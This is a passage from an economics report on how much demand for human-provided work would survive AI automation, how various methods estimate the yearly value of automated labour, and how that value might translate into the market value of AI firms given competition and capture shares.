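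In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas argues that both are true. His "relational sector" covers education, care, therapy, hospitality and some local services, which employ nearly 50 million Americans. A job can belong to this sector even if machines take over most of its tasks. Imas told Patel that much of a doctor's work is filling out insurance documents and calling drug companies. If machines did all of that and patients still paid extra to hear the diagnosis from a person, the doctor's job would be relational.

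Structural change is the movement of spending and workers between sectors as an economy grows. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, compared with less than 2% now. People eat more now but spend a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on other things, increasingly services. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) models this process using household data from the United States and India and national data from 39 countries. Imas, who relies on this model, reports that rising incomes explain over 75% of the shifts in it, and that changes in relative prices, such as those behind Baumol's cost disease, explain the rest. If AI makes most products cheap, he expects people to spend the savings on services they value partly because a person provides them.

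His opening example is Starbucks. Coffee is easy to make by machine, and the company spent several years automating its shops to improve thin margins. It then concluded that this was a mistake and began to hire more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay. This is weak evidence that customers prefer to be served by people, since an automated shop could also offer ceramic cups. Customers may also have disliked the automated shops because the service was worse, in which case better machines would bring them back.

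Imas doesn't claim that labour's share of income will rise or even hold steady. He claims that in rich countries it will remain substantial.

### If incomes rise tenfold

How substantial depends on the income elasticity of demand for human-provided work:

income elasticity = % change in spending ÷ % change in income

If the elasticity stays the same as incomes grow, the share of income that people spend on this work changes like this:

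new share = old share × (new income ÷ old income)^(income elasticity − 1)

The small economy produces 100 a year and pays its 100 workers 0.6 each. Suppose people spend 10% of total income, or 10, on work done by people. Machines then take over all the other work, and total income rises to 1,000. The last column assumes that the workers receive all the spending on work done by people and share it equally.

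| Income elasticity | Spending on human-provided work | Share of income | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | 200 | 20% | 2.00 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, spending on human-provided work triples, but workers still earn only about half as much as before because they have lost all their other pay. They break even at an elasticity of about 0.78. An elasticity above 1 makes the share grow, but the elasticity can't stay above 1 forever because the share can't exceed 100%.

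Nobody knows the true income elasticity of demand for human work. Imas notes that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and that the ratio was much larger for categories such as eating out, entertainment and education. This suggests an elasticity above 1 for those categories, but a restaurant bill covers rent and ingredients as well as labor. The figures also don't show that diners want a human waiter, since few restaurants offer them a robot that is just as good. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data, and suggested asking people what they would pay for a service done entirely by machines, and for the same service with one task left to a person.

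### What people pay for a human maker

Experiments have begun to measure demand for work done by people, mostly with art and writing. Imas thinks this demand is hard to satisfy because people want things that others can't have. Imas and Madarász (2024) found in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* that the more people are barred from getting a good, the more others will pay for it. In some of their experiments, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much when they learned that a random group would be excluded.

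Imas and Graelin Mandel then had people bid real money for art prints. Each participant saw a print described as made by a person or with AI, and as either the only copy or one of 500. According to Imas's essay, being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and that of AI prints by 21%, though he later told Patel that it made no difference for the AI prints. The result suggests that buyers see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce. Its implications for nursing or childcare are less clear, because people don't usually want these services for their exclusivity.

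People's stated preferences may not affect what they pay. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested this by giving 654 Americans the first part of a short story written by GPT-4. Half believed that the author Jason Brown had written it, and the rest knew that it came from AI. Participants then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending.

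The readers who knew about the AI rated the story clearly lower, especially for authenticity. But the two groups' offers differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, and did not differ significantly even among the 36.6% who said they would pay more for human writing. Very little money was at stake and the readers were already halfway through the story, so the experiment can't rule out a premium for a human-made novel or painting.

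*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) describes a study by Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam of a large online image platform that began to accept AI images in December 2022, if sellers labelled them. Total sales rose 39%, but sales of non-AI images fell, and the number of artists who didn't use AI dropped by 23%. Typical buyers wanted a picture for a blog post or a pamphlet, so they had little reason to care who made it. Many of the illustrators and photographers who supply these pictures would therefore fall outside the relational sector, even though their work is creative.

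### Trammell's condition

Human-provided work could keep a large share of income even if people want only a little of it. Trammell imagines that machines produce more and more while the amount of human-provided work stays the same. If the quantity of machine-made goods doubles and their price halves, people spend as much on them as before. If the price falls by more than half, people spend less, and the share of spending that goes to human-provided work rises. So labour keeps its share if each doubling of machine-made goods cuts the value of one more unit by at least half.

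In symbols, K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human-provided work, and MU is marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from one more unit. Prices are proportional to marginal utility, because otherwise people could gain by buying more of one thing and less of the other. If all income goes on consumption,

labour share = L × MU_L ÷ (L × MU_L + K × MU_K)

With L and MU_L fixed, the labour share stays above zero as K grows if, from some point on,

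−(% change in MU_K ÷ % change in K) ≥ 1

The labour share is constant if the ratio stays at 1, and falls towards zero if the ratio stays below 1 by some margin.

Trammell's example gives total satisfaction as

u(K, L) = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Work done by people can provide at most 1 of the 11 available units of satisfaction, and people could live well without it. When the amount of this work, L, is fixed at 1, one more unit of it is always worth 0.37 units of satisfaction.

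| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more unit | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 99% |

The labour share approaches 100% because people eventually have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want. The same result holds for any utility function of this kind in which satisfaction from machine-made goods has an upper limit.

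Human-provided work is also a luxury in this example. At the prices when K is 5, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys none of it, while a very rich person spends about five sixths of their budget on it.

### New goods and limited time

Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero in the long run, mainly because inventors keep creating new products for people to spend money on. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers' share of GDP is still close to zero. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to less than 20% today because rivals introduced so many other drinks. Advanced AI could invent new products much faster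 than people have.

Imas replied to Patel that performers are the wrong comparison, since his own argument covers doctors and many other service workers. Care and teaching have kept employing people as economies grew. But Trammell says this is because no machine could do the work, and his explanation fits the history at least as well as a preference for people does. The past growth of these jobs is therefore weak evidence of how many would remain once machines could do them as well as people.

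Buyers' time also limits demand for services provided by people, since these often take up hours that buyers could spend on something else. Trammell thinks rich people who prefer Waymo's driverless cars wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people may turn down free theatre tickets for the same reason. This argument applies less to services that people need anyway. A patient who has to spend the night in hospital gives up no extra time by having a human nurse.

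### Imitations and changing tastes

If buyers can't tell a machine's work from a person's, a seller can charge the human price for the machine's work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether people or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite. Even among those most hostile to AI art, at least a third chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed that a person had made it.

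Imitations can also drive honest sellers out of the market. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a person's painting and $20 for an AI's, but can't tell them apart, and half the paintings on sale are made by AI. A buyer who knows this will offer about $60. A painter who needs $80 to cover the cost of a painting then stops selling, so the proportion of AI paintings rises and the price drops further. Reliable certificates would solve the problem, and Imas expects that certifying where things come from will become a job. In-person services are safer, at least until robots can pass for human.

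Tastes may also change. Some people argue that a generation used to AI will consider an AI therapist the better product. Imas answered in the Patel interview that evolution favours people who want human company, because they are more likely to find a partner and have children. But a habit can spread within a single generation, much faster than evolution works. A person could also insist on a human spouse and still be happy with an AI accountant. Trammell expects even the insistence on human judges and lawmakers to be temporary, because societies with more efficient AI-run systems would tend to outcompete the others.

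### Where the money goes next

Patel raised a different objection. People who earn money by serving other people spend some of it on machine-made goods, but machines don't pay people such as baristas for their services, so money seems to leave the human economy until little is left.

Workers' spending on machine-made goods does not by itself reduce demand for human-provided work, because the money goes to the machines' owners, who can spend it on such work. Suppose total income is 1,000 and everyone spends 10% of their income on human-provided work. Workers earn 100 and spend 90 of it on machine-made goods. The owners earn 900 and spend 90 of it on human-provided work, which returns to workers the amount they spent on machine-made goods. If the owners spent only 2% of their income this way and workers still spent 10%, workers would earn about 22 instead of 100. The labour share therefore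 depends mostly on how much of their income the owners choose to spend on human-provided work.

Owners may also prefer to build more machines. If they reinvest half of all output and machines do all the building, only 500 is left for consumption, and 10% of that is 50. The effect may be smaller than this, though. Trammell points out that the price of robots could fall faster than their number grows, in which case investment would take a modest share of income even while the stock of machines grew very rapidly.

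People who never feel they have enough capital save more than others and so own a growing share of it. If they start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows 10% a year while everyone else's grows 5%, they own half after about a century. Imas told Patel that rich industrialists have usually ended up spending their money, for example on libraries. Patel and Trammell answered that the founders died and their heirs or foundations spent the fortune, which longer lives could prevent. Imas had no reply to the possibility that a few such people might dominate the economy. That possibility is the most serious objection to a lasting labour share, since it would hold even if almost everyone still preferred human teachers and nurses, but it would probably take generations to matter.

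### Full automation and the limit on capital's share

Full automation in the literal sense is impossible as long as anyone pays for work because a person does it. The phrase is still useful for tasks whose results buyers would value just as much from a machine. The survey by Grace and colleagues used this narrower meaning, and its respondents forecast that full automation of labour would arrive soon after 2100. Trammell suggests that human-intrinsic goods are a reason to question, or even rule out, that forecast, but the survey left out work of this kind.

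Human-provided work also limits capital's share of income, here including land:

highest capital share = 1 − (share of output consumed × share of consumption that pays for human-provided work)

If people consume 80% of output and spend a tenth of that on work done by people, capital's share of output is at most 92%. If half of output is reinvested and an income elasticity of 0.5 lowers the share of consumption spent on such work to 3.2%, the limit rises to 98.4%. Restrepo's ceiling on the labour share doesn't apply to this work, because he assumes that enough compute can replace any worker. Trammell adds that a few top entertainers could receive most of what labour still earns. Typical wages would then keep falling as a fraction of GDP even if the labour share didn't.

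## Estimating the yearly value of automated work

Even if buyers keep paying for some human work, machines would do most of today's paid tasks under full automation. Economists disagree widely about how much that would add to yearly output. Cunningham (2025) lists forecasts of AI's effect on growth that range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. The forecasts differ both because the forecasters have different beliefs about AI and because their methods measure different things.

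### The wage bill

The simplest method is to add up what workers earn. In its launch statement, reproduced in thezvi's *You Better Mechanize*, Mechanize estimates that American workers earn about $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide about $60 trillion, and calls these earnings its potential market.

US employees were paid about $15 trillion in 2024, according to the national accounts, including employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance. Self-employed people earned around $2 trillion more, though part of that is a return on their shops, vans and other capital. The International Labour Organization estimates that about 52% of world output goes to labour, including the self-employed. With world output at about $110 trillion, that is about $57 trillion. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) uses a lower figure of about $50 trillion.

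The world total includes the incomes of many farmers and street traders who earn very little. A machine that costs $5,000 a year can't profitably replace a farmer who makes $2,000, so some of the work behind the $60 trillion wouldn't be profitable to automate until machines became much cheaper.

A bigger problem is that the wage bill isn't what AI companies would earn. Suppose a country pays a million bookkeepers $50,000 each, or $50 billion in all, and AI can do the same work for a tenth of the cost. If competition pushes the price down to the cost, AI companies take in $5 billion, unless customers respond by buying more bookkeeping:

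new spending = old spending × (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − price elasticity)

The price elasticity is the percentage rise in the amount bought when the price falls by 1%.

| Price elasticity | Bookkeeping bought | Spending on it | Gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | same as before | $5 billion | $45 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | $16 billion | $68 billion |
| 1 | 10 times as much | $50 billion | $115 billion |
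| 1.5 | 32 times as much | $158 billion | $216 billion |

The buyers' gain, in the last column, is what customers save on the bookkeeping they already bought plus the benefit they get from the extra bookkeeping beyond what they pay for it. Revenue equals the old wage bill only if the elasticity is 1, and the buyers' gain is larger than the revenue in every row.

The buyers' gain isn't the country's gain either, because the bookkeepers have lost their pay. In the first row, customers buy no more than before. If all the bookkeepers find other work that is just as productive, the country is $45 billion a year better off. If none of them ever works again, the country has the same books as before, has spent $5 billion on AI, and has gained only the bookkeepers' free time.

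### Adding up cost savings

Daron Acemoglu's estimate, probably the best known, starts from savings instead of pay. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

gain in productivity ≈ share of GDP spent on the affected tasks × average cost saving

In a $30 trillion economy, about the size of America's, the bookkeepers' $50 billion is 0.17% of GDP. Saving 90% of it is worth $45 billion, or 0.15% of GDP, as in the first row of the table. The theorem assumes that the people and machines no longer needed are put to equally productive use elsewhere. It also explains why automating work with a large wage bill can bring only a small gain, as in Jones and Tonetti's example of a machine that costs as much as the worker it replaces.

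The 2024 version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* combines four numbers:

1. AI could help with about 20% of tasks, according to the exposure scores described earlier.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On those tasks, AI would save about 27% of labour costs.
4. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is about 15%.

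Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a total gain of 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. The total gain would be worth about $210 billion a year to the American economy by the end of the decade. Acemoglu then lowers the ten-year gain to less than 0.55% because tasks will be harder for AI to learn when success depends on context and is difficult to measure.

These inputs describe the AI of 2023 and earlier. The 27% comes from experiments with early chatbots and similar tools, and the 23% from a study of computer vision, which Acemoglu applied to AI in general. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but excludes the most important channels before he starts calculating. The objection is fair if one treats 0.71% as a forecast for AI as a whole, but the figure is a reasonable estimate of what firms could save if AI had stopped improving.

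Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and got a central estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times his. A second method, which assumes that AI will raise productivity as earlier technological revolutions did, gave them 0.8 to 1.3 points. Moderate differences in the inputs can produce a tenfold gap because the formula multiplies them together. For example, if AI can help with 60% of tasks, firms find it profitable for half of those, and the saving is 25%, the gain is 7.5% over ten years.

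Most later studies have kept the method and updated the inputs. Filippucci and co-authors applied it industry by industry to the G7 countries. According to SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, they expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries with large finance and technology industries, such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in countries such as Italy and Japan. The economists Haskel and Corrado call this kind of "task accounting" the standard approach.

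The method is inaccurate for very large changes. Suppose half of an economy's spending goes on office tasks and AI cuts their cost by 90%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 45%, which is too low because it counts savings only on the amount of office work people already bought. Economists often use logarithms instead, treating the tenfold drop in cost as a series of small ones, which gives an estimate that output more than triples. That is too high because the formula keeps office work's share of spending at half, while Baumol's cost disease implies that the share falls with each step. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and workers can change jobs, output rises to 2.3 times its original level.

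The method has a more basic problem with full automation. If machines did all American work for a tenth of its cost, the formula would give a saving of 60% × 90%, or 54% of GDP. But that saving is a gain only if the workers produce something else with their time. Under full automation they would have few other tasks to do, so the gain would have to come from producing more than before.

### Adding AI workers to a production function

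To estimate how much more, economists can treat AI as extra workers. In his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham supposes there are 100 million AI workers, each as capable as a person, and that their number doubles every year. The 100 million is roughly the number of top AI chips, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, that he expects to exist in 2030. He places all the AI workers in the United States and uses the same kind of production function as the small economy at the start of the report, with a labour share of two thirds.

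He writes that doubling the labour force every year would raise GDP by a third each year. The formula gives 59%, since 2^(2/3) is 1.59, but a third is closer for the early years because the country also has about 170 million human workers, whose number barely grows. When AI workers increase from 100 million to 200 million, the total workforce grows by only 37% and GDP by 23%. In the following two years, GDP grows by 33% and 43%.

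The small economy, whose 100 workers earn 60 of the 100 it produces, shows what happens to capital. If 100 AI workers join them and capital stays the same, output rises by 52%:

2^0.6 = 1.52

If capital also doubles, output doubles to 200. For the American economy, that gain would be worth roughly $30 trillion a year, compared with roughly $16 trillion if capital stays the same.

In this example, output rises by 100 once capital has doubled, but the extra capital costs 40 a year, leaving 60, which equals the original wage bill. The wage bill is therefore a good estimate of what a second workforce of the same size would add, before subtracting the cost of running it. Automation could be worth more than the wage bill, because a third and a fourth workforce would each add another 60 if capital grew in proportion and nothing else ran short.

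Cunningham considers the objection that firms will be slow to use AI. Suppose actual output closes only 3.5% of its gap with potential output each year, so that half of any gap remains after 20 years. If potential output doubles every year, it is 32 times its original level after five years, and actual output almost triples because even 3.5% of such a large gap is a lot. But this result depends on measuring the gap in dollars. If firms close 3.5% of it in proportional terms (using logarithms), output is only about 42% higher after five years. The second version seems more realistic, since a company can't build factories faster just because its potential has grown.

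The number of AI workers is even less certain. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the low end of the range that Restrepo cites for the human brain. At the high end, 10¹⁸, each AI worker would need a thousand chips, so 100 million chips would provide 100,000 workers. If the number of chips doubled every year, it would take another ten years to reach 100 million workers.

Cunningham also addresses bottlenecks, arguing that if some task still holds back production, AI can't yet do everything, so AGI hasn't arrived. This fits his definition of AGI, which includes physical work, but it means his estimate doesn't cover the years when AI does only some of the work.

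### GATE

Epoch AI built a model to cover those years as well. *GATE* (2025) follows money around a loop. Investment buys chips and pays for research that makes chips and software more efficient. The resulting compute can train larger models, which can do more tasks, or run more "digital workers" on the tasks AI can already do:

digital workers on a task = compute assigned to the task ÷ compute one worker needs for it

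People and digital workers produce output using capital and a fixed resource such as land, and part of that output is invested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Golub stresses that AI turns labour into something an economy can accumulate, like machines.

With the model's default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how early this happens, since tasks in the model are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.6. They then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to do, and displaced workers never change tasks. With these obstacles, world output still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.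 World output is about $110 trillion, so growth of 12% instead of the usual 3% would add roughly an extra $10 trillion in the first year.

Such growth can't last unless AI keeps taking over more tasks. If machines could do an unlimited amount of work on 30% of tasks and the displaced workers moved to the rest, the formula for bottlenecks implies that total labour input would rise about 2.5-fold. Growth of 20% a year would reach that limit in five years.

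Some of GATE's results are plainly wrong as forecasts. The default settings give world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They also give an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but the model makes investment look better than it is. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), notes that the model lets AI replace people at every task without robots or other equipment. The model also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would raise growth. Epoch AI doesn't treat GATE's results as its own forecasts and considers the model's numbers much less reliable than its general patterns.

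### Three scenarios for 2030

The most detailed recent estimate covers a shorter period and a smaller change. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, model the American economy up to 2030. They divide workers into cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of them, and all others, which AI doesn't affect directly. The model leaves out advances in robotics. The gain in productivity follows Hulten's theorem:

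productivity gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × gain each time

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2%. The exact solution is 2.9%, so the approximation is still good for a change of this size. The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, which means that people or machines get 57% more done.

This productivity gain is the same whether AI assists a worker or replaces one, but the choice affects who receives the money. When AI replaces a worker, all the pay for that work goes to the owners of capital, even if the saving is small. Some displaced workers then look for jobs outside cognitive work, and many are unemployed for a while because changing occupations, such as from software engineer to electrician, takes time.

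| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
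| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extra GDP in 2030 would be about $0.5 trillion, $2.7 trillion or $10.7 trillion at 2024 prices, depending on the scenario. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. Cognitive workers' total pay is 31% lower, and other workers' total pay rises by nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up for the cognitive workers' losses.

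GDP rises far more than productivity in these scenarios because the economy also adds capital, in amounts that are hard to believe. Without AI, the capital stock in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so 13.8% more capital is worth almost half a year of GDP, and 56.3% more nearly two years. The economy would have to add almost all of it between mid-2026 and 2030. Even the substantial scenario would nearly double American investment, which is now about $5 trillion a year.

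Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that past saving rates wouldn't supply this much capital, but they argue that compute is quick to build and that investors around the world can pay for it. When they assume capital is harder to add, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32% to 21%, and the average wage goes from 10% higher than it would be without AI to 9% lower.

GDP also counts the replacement of worn-out capital as output. At the paper's depreciation rate of 5% a year, replacing the additional capital would take about 10 of the 32 percentage points in the extreme scenario. AI chips wear out or become obsolete faster than that, so people could consume even less of the gain.

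Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expect of AI and ran the answers through the model, which gave a median GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. Korinek said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. But the scenarios barely differ before 2028, so it will be hard to tell them apart from early GDP figures. Even the extreme scenario is far from full automation, since people in it still do 70% of today's work without AI.

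### Ordinary work or research

AI's effect on research adds very little in these scenarios. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues consider this a lower bound because new ideas in their model don't improve AI.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the economy, whereas many heads of AI companies expect it to come mainly from research. American labour productivity has grown by 1.9% a year since 1988, and they estimate that research and development (R&D) accounts for only about 0.4 percentage points of that. Half of the growth came from more capital per worker, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The United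 States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D.

Erdil and Barnett add that research is hard to automate. By their count, reasoning alone is enough for only 6 of the 14 tasks on O\*NET's list for medical scientists. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and similar work. An AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, so they expect ordinary work to be automated first. They later co-founded Mechanize, whose business depends on this view.

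One reply is that AI research could be automated early. AI researchers earn so much that replacing them would save money even if AI workers are expensive to run. Mistakes also matter less in research, where one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, than in surgery, where the surgeon has to be reliable every time. Few regulations would prevent the change, and AI companies already have detailed records of how their own researchers work. AI's rapid progress in programming and mathematics since the essay came out supports this reply. A country might also automate research on chips and weapons first to gain power, even if automating shops and offices would add more to GDP.

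Erdil and Barnett doubt that automated AI research would speed up progress for long without more compute for experiments. They calculate that if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers' effort and experiments is as low as 0.7, the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient.

The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Erdil and Barnett accept that automating all R&D and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Three extra points of growth would be worth $0.9 trillion to the American economy in the first year, far less than the $16 trillion or more from doubling the labour force. But after about 24 years, the extra growth alone would have doubled output. Broad automation is therefore the better basis for estimating AI's value in a single year soon after it arrives, but automating research could matter as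 much or more over several decades.

### What GDP leaves out

All these methods count only what people buy and sell. If a family that used to pay a lawyer $300 for a will now gets one free from a chatbot and spends the $300 on something else, GDP doesn't change, even though the family now has both the will and the other purchase. The methods also omit household work. If a robot takes over a family's cooking and cleaning, GDP includes the price of the robot but not the time the family saves. Korinek and colleagues leave AI's use at home out of their scenarios for this reason.

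Lives saved are probably the largest omission. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Around 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars prevented half of those deaths, the benefit would be about $260 billion a year by that standard, or almost 1% of GDP. But measured GDP might fall slightly at first, because hospitals and repair shops would have less work.

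Medicine could bring larger gains of the same kind. GDP would include the sales of a drug that cured a common cancer, but not the extra years its patients lived. Once the patent expired and the price dropped, the drug's contribution to GDP could shrink even as it saved more people.

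## Turning yearly value into a market capitalisation

Shareholders receive even less of automation's value than GDP measures. The owner of a chatbot that writes a family's will for free may earn nothing from it. To estimate what automation would be worth to shareholders, one starts from the yearly gain and works towards the money firms could pay out:

value of the firms = (yearly gain − running costs − new investment) × capture share × (1 − tax rate) ÷ (r − g)

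The yearly gain is what customers would otherwise pay people for the same work. Running costs include electricity and repairs, and new investment pays for replacing worn-out machines and adding more. The capture share is the fraction of the remaining gain that the firms keep as profit instead of passing it to customers, suppliers or workers. Investors require a yearly return of r, and profits grow at a yearly rate of g.

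If r is 8%, a dollar of profit a year from now is worth 93 cents today. If profits grow 3% a year, the following year's $1.03 is worth 88 cents today, and each later payment is worth about 5% less than the one before. If the payments continue for ever, their total value today is $20, which is 1 ÷ (8% − 3%). Without growth, it would be $12.50.

### From $60 trillion of wages to a share value

Suppose the world's wage bill is $60 trillion a year, and machines take over all of that work at a tenth of the cost, or $6 trillion. If the $6 trillion covers new investment as well as running costs, the saving is $54 trillion a year. The table shows what the firms that provide the machines would be worth, in trillions of dollars.

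| Capture share | Customers pay | Yearly profit | Value if r − g is 5% | Value if r − g is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 | 27 | 540 | 270 |
| 20% | 16.8 | 10.8 | 216 | 108 |
| 5% | 8.7 | 2.7 | 54 | 27 |

These values are pre-tax illustrations, not forecasts. A 25% tax on profits would lower every value by a quarter. The values count only savings on work that people do today, so they leave out whatever a larger economy would produce.

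The wage figure matters less than the other inputs. Starting from $50 trillion instead of $60 trillion lowers every value by a sixth, while raising r − g from 5% to 10% halves every value. Using a capture share of 5% instead of 20% lowers the value by three quarters, and nobody knows the future capture share even to within a factor of two.

### How much of the gain firms keep

Past innovations suggest that AI companies would keep only a small share of the value they create. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises research by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that American innovators have kept about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations since the Second World War, on top of a normal return on their investment. They kept about 7% at first, but these extra profits shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired and rivals copied or improved on the original.

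In the valuation formula, g is negative when profits shrink. A 7% share of $54 trillion is $3.8 trillion. With r at 8%, profits that start at $3.8 trillion and shrink by 20% a year are worth $13.5 trillion. If they grew by 3% a year instead, they would be worth $76 trillion.

Nordhaus used the dot-com boom to show how much a mistake about capture, the share of gains that firms keep, can distort a valuation. Computer, software and telecommunications firms gained about $6 trillion in value between 1995 and 2000. In his example, faster innovation could justify a rise of that size if the firms kept 90% of the gains, but only $400 billion if they kept the historical share.

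Large firms may now keep more of the value they create. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites evidence that American firms' average markup over marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) rose from about 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Part of a markup pays for fixed costs such as research, however. The paper's simulation assumes that the owners of AI models keep 25% of the value added in cognitive work.

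That capture share is smaller than it sounds because it is a share of what customers pay, not of what they save. If the firms in the example kept a quarter of their revenue, they would charge $8 trillion for machines that cost $6 trillion. The $2 trillion they earned would be less than 4% of the $54 trillion saving. To capture 20% of the saving, they would have to keep 64% of their revenue.

Competition between model makers pushes the share down. In the earlier example, AI does the work of a $50,000 bookkeeper for $5,000. A maker without rivals could charge almost $50,000, but two makers with equally good systems would undercut each other until the price was close to $5,000.

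Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit prices even if the leading companies never undercut each other. If an open model also costs $5,000 to run but makes mistakes that cost the client an extra $2,000, the maker of the better system can charge at most $7,000. At that price it earns $2,000 of a $45,000 saving, or about 4%. To keep earning that, it has to keep spending money to stay ahead of the open models.

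Owners of scarce inputs can take a large part of the gain. If there are too few chips to do all the work customers want, customers bid up the price of using a chip until it takes most of what the chip saves them. Current profits follow this pattern. NVIDIA, which designs most of the leading AI chips, kept two thirds of its revenue as operating profit in its latest quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports a margin of 10% for Anthropic. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI, but *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss larger than that.

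| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | three months to 25 October | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| Anthropic (adjusted) | January to June | $16.3 billion | $1.6 billion | 10% |
| OpenAI | July to September | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion | −109% |

Anthropic's adjusted figure excludes share-based pay, among other items. Under standard accounting, the company lost $80 billion, mostly because of a non-cash change in the value of its convertible notes.

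The laboratories' low margins partly reflect spending on growth and future models, so they don't prove that selling AI is unprofitable. For every dollar it spent on compute, Anthropic took in 67 cents in the last quarter of 2025 and about two dollars in the second quarter of 2026. But it has signed contracts for $630 billion of compute, nearly 14 years of revenue at its second-quarter pace, and it can't cancel 70% of that. Competition is also strong. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI regained momentum partly through aggressive price cuts.

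A 20% capture share would require automation's suppliers to keep 64% of their combined revenue. NVIDIA keeps more than that, but most of its revenue is a cost to other AI companies, so its margin doesn't show that the suppliers could do so together. The margin also gives rivals a strong reason to make more chips.

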